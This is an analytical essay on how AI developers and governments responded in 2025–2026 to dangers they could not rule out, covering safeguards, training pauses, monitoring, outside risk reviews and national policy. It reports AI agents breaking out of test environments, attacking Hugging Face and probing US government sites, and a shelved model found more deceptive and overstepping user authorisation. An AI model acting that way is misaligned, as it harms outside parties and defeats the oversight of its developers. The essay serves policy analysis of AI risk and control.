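The Los Alamos physicists calculated an upper limit on the danger of their bomb, but AI developers can't do the same for their next model. When Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, can no longer show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, a "cannot rule out" trigger requires them to add safeguards as if it had that capability. Both companies have used this trigger since 2025, and in 2026 OpenAI also stopped some of its training for weeks at a time. Both kept releasing more capable models during this period.

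### From missing evidence to a duty

Suppose a developer's policy calls for extra safeguards if the chance that a model could help a novice build a biological weapon is above 10%, but its tests give only a range of probabilities. The developer could add the safeguards only when the whole range is above 10%, or as soon as any part of it is.

| Chance of the dangerous capability, given the tests | Act only on proof of danger | Act if danger cannot be ruled out |
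|---|---|---|
| 0–5% | No new safeguards | No new safeguards |
| 2–40% | No new safeguards | New safeguards |
| 20–60% | New safeguards | New safeguards |

If the developer runs no tests, the range is 0–100%, so the first rule never requires safeguards and the second always does. The first rule works like Bewley's inertia rule with an ordinary release as the status quo. Under the second, the safeguards are the status quo, and the developer needs evidence to drop them.

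Developers don't publish ranges like these. They mostly test a model on tasks that are easier than the dangerous ones but need some of the same skills, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed. A model that fails these tests is very unlikely to manage the dangerous task, but passing them doesn't show whether it could. As models improve, developers therefore lose this evidence of safety well before they have proof of danger.

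In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on what the model could do (METR 2026). Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR concluded that it could not set a limit without writing more hard tasks. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread difficult instructions. METR based this judgement on the evidence as a whole, as developers usually have to do once a model passes most of the tests.

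A developer that must keep safeguards in place until it can rule out a danger has a reason to pay for better tests, since only better evidence can free it from the safeguards. It is also tempted to announce that it has ruled out the danger when its evidence is weak, especially if the safeguards are expensive and outsiders can't check the claim.

### Biological weapons, 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections without having determined whether the model needed them. It explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it "could not rule out the need". Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules it had written for itself, required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had fallen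 well short of this threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better on related tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tried before.

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers, and made its model harder to steal by limiting how much data could leave its network and requiring two people to approve certain actions. The classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block harmless questions. Anthropic could remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold, so a mistaken precaution would have been fairly easy to correct. It also wanted practice with the new safeguards before it was sure it needed them.

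To release Opus 4, Anthropic also had to rule out that the model needed the next level of protection, called ASL-4, and it said it had done so. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that in 2023 the company had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached the level below, but its May 2025 policy contained no public definition. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Even if the revision was reasonable, outsiders could not easily check whether Opus 4 was safely below an unpublished standard.

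Anthropic's safeguards were weaker than the company had believed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second public risk assessment, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. It also raised its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low".

OpenAI took similar precautions that summer. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has "High" capability in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. In June 2025 the company announced more testing, outside experts and tighter security because its models were approaching this level. In July it released ChatGPT agent with the safeguards for a High model, although it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached the threshold. Axios'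 *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that by December OpenAI was warning of a similar level of danger from hacking and setting up an advisory council of security specialists.

In each of these cases, the company added safeguards and released its models. Being unable to rule out danger affected how the companies released their models, but there is little sign that it affected whether they did.

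### Astra and the first pause

OpenAI's framework has a second level, "Critical", for capabilities that are dangerous even before release, and it requires safeguards during development too. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. Such a model could do serious damage from inside the company's own network. In April 2025 OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards would be good enough, so its rule was to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had.

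On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in an upcoming model called Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had reached this conclusion only the night before. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and planned further tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggests this may have been the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on its own model because of hacking risks.

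Work that met the requirements could continue. OpenAI could argue that it had followed its rules, since it had not found that Astra was Critical and was already specifying stricter controls. Under the framework, the company is to "start to work on safeguards" when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and to halt development only when a model has crossed it. So OpenAI stopped only some of the work while it was unsure whether Astra was Critical, and would have had to stop all development if it had confirmed this. The effect of a "cannot rule out" trigger depends heavily on what the developer must then do.

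OpenAI's longest confirmed pause had a different cause, its own agents' attack on Hugging Face, which the company discovered on 20 July. It stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. Late that month it also began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards success) for its latest models intended for release. This chronology comes from Kahn (2026), *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, and places the start of the pause before the announcement about Astra. Astra had also not taken part in the attack, so the incident must have started the pause, though doubts about Astra probably helped to prolong the wider slowdown.

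OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold while it trained on a smaller scale and looked for signs of misbehaviour. The company had also begun to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning, and all tests involving tools, for models at least as capable as its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitoring had previously covered only the work it considered most dangerous. OpenAI estimated that the monitors used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models they monitored. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) also reports that the company was moving resources to safety.

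The monitoring system also has a "cannot rule out" rule. When it raises its most serious alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule is stricter than the one for Astra because doubt alone is enough to stop the work. It is also much easier to follow, since the company temporarily pauses one run instead of delaying a whole model.

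### The second pause and a shelved model

On 20 September another OpenAI agent acted outside its test environment. The company disclosed this five days later and paused training of its latest models again. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to need more pauses. Such confidence is hard for an outsider to check, but OpenAI gave a more specific condition in a technical report. It would first confirm that it had fixed the fault and then have testers attack the system again.

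Kahn concludes that the measures OpenAI had announced in August were not sufficient, which is clearly right if their purpose was to keep agents inside their test environments. They may still have limited the damage. The July incident involved thousands of agents, hundreds of which took part in the attack, while the known incident in September involved one agent on an information-search task. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that the monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that staff received it three minutes later. OpenAI then abandoned that training run and planned a new one. The comparison with July is rough, since a single agent was unlikely to do as much harm as a large group.

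Three days after the second pause, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to what users had authorised. The tests had found a problem, so the decision did not depend on the "cannot rule out" trigger. Any developer with a minimum standard for behaviour would have had to respond, and a model that deceives its users is also a poor product.

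Anthropic had incidents as well. The same Beijing newspaper reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which Claude models had acted outside their test environments. Two of the affected companies did not know until Anthropic told them. Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze the set-up of some of its reinforcement learning, and paused training it did not consider essential.

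Anthropic wrote to Congress that the cause was people setting up the tests wrongly, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", but later backed away from the letter. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the company over this and other decisions, and how its chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitted that it could have handled the letter better. A faulty set-up can explain why a model was able to reach real systems, but it doesn't settle whether the model should have noticed and stopped. Not knowing the answer to that question would have been a reason for more caution.

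### What carried on

Developers still released new models. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked them first, second and third. OpenAI's ranking suggests that a developer can pause for a few weeks and remain among the leaders, though it is weak evidence about the effects of a year-long pause.

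*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated the capabilities of Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought most of the speedup probably came from AI doing AI research. A company that doubled its pace but stopped completely for four weeks a year would still advance about 1.85 times as fast as before.

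Investment grew too. By late October 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, and includes some spending unrelated to AI. Part of these companies' business is renting computers to developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Calvin criticises Anthropic for, among other things, its deals for $500 billion of computing power. If Anthropic spread that sum evenly over ten years, it would pay nearly $1 billion a week, whether or not the chips were training anything.

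Whatever the motive for this spending, it makes scaling harder to stop, because anyone who argues for a pause now also has to justify the cost of idle machines.

Developers also weakened their written commitments to pause, or added conditions to them. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. According to Axios, the company argued that if one developer stopped while others went on without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". The Careful developer in the two-player race faces the same problem. Calvin also objected that a separate compliance document contained no binding rules about how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei defended both documents, saying the company needs flexibility.

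OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions limit how far a company can relax its safeguards in a single step, but they would not prevent a gradual decline in which each developer stays slightly safer than the least careful one.

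When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it warned investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) treats the warning as a sign of how little the company has to fear from regulators, since it still went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The warning is weaker evidence than it seems, because lawyers fill such filings with anything that might go wrong so that investors will find it harder to sue. It also doesn't specify how often Anthropic expects to release such a model or what safeguards it would add. Even so, in May 2025 the company cited its inability to rule out a danger as a reason for more protection, while the filing warned that a similar inability might not prevent a release.

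### How strong is the evidence for low risk?

A developer that decides when its own precautions apply also decides when it has ruled out a danger. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that there was little chance of catastrophe from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It reasoned that models were unlikely to have strong abilities that they could hide, that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to exist unnoticed, and that monitoring and other barriers would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave. Anthropic rated the risk as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, and acknowledged that models might hide more, or recognise tests more often, than it believed.

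In October, METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic's rating but not with much of the reasoning behind it (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

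A simple calculation shows why the reason for a low rating matters. Suppose that

P(catastrophe) = P(model is capable) × P(it tries, if capable) × P(nobody stops it, if it tries).

A developer might put these three probabilities at 2%, 5% and 20%, which gives a risk of 0.02%. If only the first figure rests on good evidence, and each of the others could be as high as 50%, the risk could be as high as 0.5%. If a later model had an 80% chance of being capable, the risk would be 0.8% with the developer's other two figures, but 20% if those were both 50%. In absolute terms, weak evidence about safeguards therefore matters much more once models are strong. If models improve as quickly as METR estimates, a rating that depends on what they can't do may soon be out of date.

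Jurkovic and colleagues called the October review "relatively lightweight", and it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR had more access for two documents that it published on 5 November. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but outsiders must take much of the support for them on trust. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but judges it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's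 early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had reached a different conclusion from largely the same evidence. Under a strict "cannot rule out" rule, METR's opinion would have been enough to trigger the warning.

In an earlier disagreement of this kind, METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of "very low" risk from automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version. Outside review can therefore change a developer's claims, though there is less evidence so far that it changes the systems the developer builds.

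### Hedging or aggression?

When companies could not rule out that a particular model was dangerous, they mostly relied on classifiers, monitoring and temporary pauses. OpenAI said its security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Its monitoring also takes computing power that the company could use for training.

The overall pace of development is harder to classify, because continued scaling can be either inaction or an aggressive move, depending on the developer's reasons. Anthropic's strategy comes close to an aggressive move. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei wrote that the company has much more influence over how others behave if it is "at the frontier", which gives it a reason to speed up whenever a rival does. It also gave rivals' behaviour as the reason for dropping its commitment to pause. So it hedges against the danger in each model, while its fear of falling behind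 pushes it to build a more dangerous one. OpenAI's conduct looks similar from outside, but its reasons for continuing are less clear from what it has published.

One less flattering explanation for the hedging, offered by people who distrust the companies, is fear of liability. If a company's agents break into another business, the victim can sue, and a record of precautions will help the company in court. This explanation fits the timing of the pauses, which followed incidents with identifiable victims. It fits the announcement about Astra less well, because a public statement that a model may be able to break into critical systems would help anyone who later sued over it. Liability also gives a company little reason to worry about a disaster so large that the company would go bankrupt anyway.

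Concern for reputation explains some of the timing. OpenAI announced its second pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. But Micah Carroll, who works there, wrote that all use of its most capable models "remains stopped", which suggests that at least part of the pause had begun before the announcement. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue," But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* that OpenAI seems to have known about another incident for many months before it became public. Concern for reputation would explain that delay, but it would not explain the Astra announcement unless OpenAI thought that a warning about a model's power would also advertise the model.

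Caution may have cost OpenAI less because of commercial timing. The September pause affected internal research, while ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid services for other companies kept running. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but had a successor on sale by mid-November, so the decision delayed some revenue by weeks. However, a company interested only in timing would probably not have paused its largest training run or accepted a permanent 20% surcharge for monitoring.

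Sincere concern about catastrophe is the hardest motive to test, because it would lead to many of the same actions as the other three. Amodei answered Calvin by listing things Anthropic had done for safety at a commercial cost, such as delaying its Mythos model and supporting state laws when that was politically risky. He conceded that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each. The best evidence of sincerity would be a costly precaution that a company took before any incident, did not announce, and could not use to improve its product. Some may exist, but the public record contains few of them because companies did not announce them.

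Motive alone does not explain the timing. OpenAI's leaders had worried publicly about dangerous models since at least 2023, yet until the summer of 2026 the company did not monitor all the training in which its models used tools. The evidence changed that summer. The July incident and one in September each led to a pause in training, and test results led to the restrictions on Astra and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. Companies chose to announce these pauses, and there may have been others with less visible causes. But if the pattern holds, developers will respond fairly quickly to dangers that produce an incident or a bad test result, and much more slowly to a model that has learned to behave well whenever it recognises a test.

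## What have governments done about AI dangers they cannot measure?

In 2025 and 2026, the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom all took steps against AI dangers that none of them could estimate. Governments usually have to ask developers for the results of tests the developers run on their own models. Most of the new measures were voluntary for companies, and all four governments continued to promote AI.

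### The White House

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme for developers to give national security agencies 30 days to examine the models most capable of hacking. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government gained no power to approve or block a release. In early August, two weeks after OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the White House asked companies to review a new safety framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026).

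On 12 September Dario Amodei said that the industry should slow down so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk agreed. Trump answered the next day, according to ABC13 Houston's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He accepted that AI needed some rules but named none, and he blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council, told the executives that they could slow down without the government if they agreed among themselves. Amodei and his rivals had already explained that they found this hard because each feared that the others, or a Chinese company, would carry on.

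Trump's reasoning does not fit the race models very well. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team with a bigger lead takes more care because it can do so and still win. Trump thought the American lead was large ("a pretty good period") and treated it as a reason not to slow down. That makes sense if he thought losing to China would be about as bad as a catastrophe, or that a catastrophe was very unlikely. His remark about things that won't happen suggests the second.

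Sixteen days later he signed a safety accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord had no deadlines at first and still has no penalties, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The task force responsible for it, chaired by the director of national intelligence, adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026) first reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December the task force and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's goals (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). By the end of the month each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models. Reviews by company boards and standards for controlling models are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor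 model safety’*).

Outside auditors are a fairly cheap hedge against risks that governments cannot measure. How much they help depends on what companies let them see and publish. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review, which suggests that companies will want a say in both.

The government may have more power in practice than it has on paper. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the administration's current approach already amounts to requiring approval before release. If so, nobody outside the government can tell what standard a model has to meet. The independence of an informal veto also depends on the people who advise on it. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that staff at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, were reporting informally to a White House office.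 A president who wants to win the AI race might not welcome a finding that the leading American model is unsafe.

### Congress and California

Congress has drafted many bills on frontier AI but passed no law. In July a bipartisan group in the House introduced the FRONTIER Act to require audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk under uniform national standards (Ripon Advance 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). By mid-September House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson called AI a top priority and proposed one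 big meeting, but said "we don't need everybody to panic right now."

By 4 December there were three serious proposals. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. A revised FRONTIER Act, now without its Republican co-author, would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before each release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest. It would place government testers inside the companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause other people, and let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow.

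Hashim and colleagues prefer the SAFE AI Act but think it would start too slowly. It would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months. If capabilities keep improving at twice their earlier pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic's models, those 18 months will bring as much progress as three years used to, and the regulator would begin work on models quite unlike the ones Congress had in mind.

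In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made developers take precautions before training a large model. A year later he signed a less strict one, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which mostly requires disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage in a single incident. They must also report certain incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, about what Anthropic's computing deals would cost every ten minutes at nearly $1 billion a week. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

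*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) presents California's SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma. The law lets companies design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies a chance to check it. Later laws can then rest on better information. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. California passes the test suggested earlier, that someone who is really waiting for information will make an effort to get it, while Congress mostly fails it.

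It is hard to judge how much California has learned so far, because the state's first public summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027. The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it kills or injures someone. Otherwise, a model's misbehaviour counts mainly if it deceives its own developer in a way that shows a clearly higher risk of catastrophe. Agents that break into another company's computers without hurting anyone might not qualify, although this kind of incident alarmed people in 2026. Ziosi and colleagues want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to strengthen the system of outside evaluation.

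The authors' own careers show how few people can do this work. Since finishing the paper, one author has joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives the incident reports, and one of their advisers has gone to OpenAI.

### A hotline with no agreed emergency

American and Chinese officials first met for formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Chinese side saw the talks as a way to steady the wider relationship, while the American side saw them as specialised work on risk. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks ended with the change of administration, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes mainly to how the Americans had staffed them.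 Trump and Xi did not agree to restart talks until May 2026. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls the gap of more than two years remarkable, given how fast AI was advancing.

Xi came to Washington in September and proposed that the two countries work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account in Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*. The summit produced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In the published texts, neither government promised to report anything in particular, though people often describe the outcome as an agreement to share information about AI dangers. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for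 the channel. The White House announced that both sides would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, but the Chinese text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints alongside the American one, uses "AI" throughout.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that the United States and China should each be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving their own models. By 17 November, neither government had announced who would staff the channel for these warnings or what would happen after one was sent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

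Even a vague channel could be valuable. In RAND's *Robot Insurgency* exercise, players who blamed China for the Los Angeles attack wanted to treat it as an act of war, and a believable message that an AI agent had escaped might have changed their minds. But a government that reports an escaped model also reveals what the model can do, and its rival may suspect that the warning is a cover story or a trick to make it slow down.

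The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent saw no conflict between the two steps. He regarded an American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

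### China at home

China can already stop a company from releasing a chatbot, a power that Congress is still debating. Since 2023, companies have had to register a chatbot with the authorities and put it through a security assessment before offering it to the Chinese public. China built this system to control information. The assessment deals mainly with what the chatbot writes, especially about politics, and much less with whether it could escape its operators or help someone attack a power grid.

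China's government has mostly responded to the dangers of frontier AI with plans. A framework from September 2025 listed loss of human control among the risks of AI, but it was voluntary. The State Council, the country's cabinet, put a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. In November 2026 the economic planning agency announced that China planned to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, the news site ifeng reported.

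In the same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. The essay added that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said this was the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Officials can safely cite the essay when they argue for a policy, though it is not policy itself.

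The most concrete Chinese step was a proposal of 16 October to control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. Until the final version takes effect, exporters of anything on the list must register in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. But the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases, and it does not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website. Those are two of the easiest ways for a stranger to misuse a model. The draft seems better suited to keeping valuable technology in China than to preventing misuse.

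China's government has kept pushing AI into the economy. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 90% use of AI devices and agents by 2030. Bessent said China was trying to build its own chips, so its companies were ordering few of the American ones they could still buy.

### The European Union

Of the four, only the European Union had a law in force by December 2026 that made developers assess and reduce the catastrophic risks of general-purpose models. These duties in its AI Act have applied since August 2025. The strictest cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

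A developer can avoid these duties by showing that its model does not pose such a risk. The law therefore works much like a "cannot rule out" trigger, except that it is set off by computing power instead of test results. Officials can apply a computing threshold without understanding the model, which is useful when nobody can estimate the danger, but the threshold misses capabilities that a model gains after training.

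A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how companies can comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin enforcing the duties in August 2026. It may demand documents, test models, order a company to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue. These powers are far stronger than California's, but the Commission has had them for only four months.

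The EU has also softened its approach to AI. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to the AI Act's main duties. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models began on time. That November the Commission proposed postponing the duties for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. It argued that the technical standards were not ready. Earlier in 2025 it had announced plans to withdraw a proposed directive on liability for harm from AI.

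The European Commission proposed to delay its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring software, but kept its rules for frontier models, which address catastrophes that nobody can estimate. This is the opposite of what one would expect if doubt about a danger made governments hesitate. Bias in hiring software is comparatively easy to measure, because an auditor can run thousands of applications through it and count the results. A likely reason for the Commission's choice is that the frontier rules apply to a small number of companies, most of them American, while the high-risk rules apply to thousands of European businesses. European governments were in a similar position with genetically modified crops, which mostly benefited foreign companies.

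### The United Kingdom

In 2023 the British government set up the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and studies how to control them. Since 2024 the government has said that it intends to legislate for the most powerful models. It had not introduced a bill by September 2026 (Heaton, 2026, *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose*). That month, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the existing law patchy and confused. The committee also found that the government had concentrated on AI's benefits for growth, though it had reduced some risks to national security.

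Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, responded to that month's warnings by saying that countries "have to harden and build" their defences. *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that he thought the risks had grown and that testing was "clearly insufficient". He worried about hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and models that go beyond their instructions, but he thought it took severe leaps of logic to get from these to a threat to human existence. Hardening is a sensible hedge for someone with these views, because he doesn't have to know which threat is most likely. Better protection for hospitals and power stations helps whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign state or an escaped model, though it doesn't make the models themselves safer.

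In October 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, and put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind the same day. Its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) announced a long-term inquiry the next morning. The first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), came out five weeks later and identified ten gaps in British protection against AI dangers. The government has no legal power to examine a model, make companies report incidents, or halt a release. The AI Security Institute depends on companies' cooperation, which doesn't guarantee that it will see a model before release or that anyone will act if it disagrees with the developer.

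The committee put the lack of any definition of acceptable risk first on its list. The government has paid for some of the best evidence in the world on frontier models, but it has not said which findings would make it legislate. It can therefore treat each new result as a reason to study the question further, which makes it hard to tell whether Britain is waiting for evidence or merely delaying.

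Committees can recommend laws but cannot introduce them on the government's behalf. The committee members called for measures including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention on AI safety. Britain could pursue the convention when it leads the G20 in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered the country as an impartial mediator. The White House has reportedly told G20 members not to pursue new global rules.

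### Are governments paralysed?

Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, describes a divided and inactive Congress and expects no major safety law or global cooperation before a serious incident. The prediction has been right so far about binding law in Washington. But all four governments changed their behaviour when the evidence changed, so they were not paralysed. The American accord, the incident channel, the strongest bills in Congress and the Commons inquiry all followed the incidents of summer 2026. Like the developers that paused training, governments reacted to events that had identifiable victims.

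| | Hedging | Inaction or delay | Support for the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Testing centre, outside auditors, incident channel, California's SB 53 | No federal law on frontier AI | Refusal to slow down, tighter chip controls |
| China | Incident channel, planned safety standards | General AI law still only promised | "AI Plus", its own chip industry |
| European Union | Duties for the largest models | Proposed delay for high-risk uses, no liability directive | Public money for very large AI data centres |
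| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, stronger cyber defences | No frontier bill since the promise of 2024 | Policy centred on growth |

Most entries in the last column show governments racing for ordinary economic and military reasons, and they would probably do so even if they could estimate the dangers of AI precisely. Ignorance did not prompt these moves, so they are not aggressive in the strict sense. Trump and Bessent both said they knew the United States was ahead, and China's chip programme responds to a known shortage.

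The American row shows one state doing all three things at once. Treasury Secretary Bessent negotiated the incident channel, the Commerce Department tests models and cuts off China's supply of chips, and Congress is putting off a vote. Each is doing its usual job. Together these could be a coherent policy of racing while taking some precautions, which is roughly how Bessent presents it. The policy becomes incoherent when one office has to serve both purposes, as the testing centre might if its staff answer to the White House.

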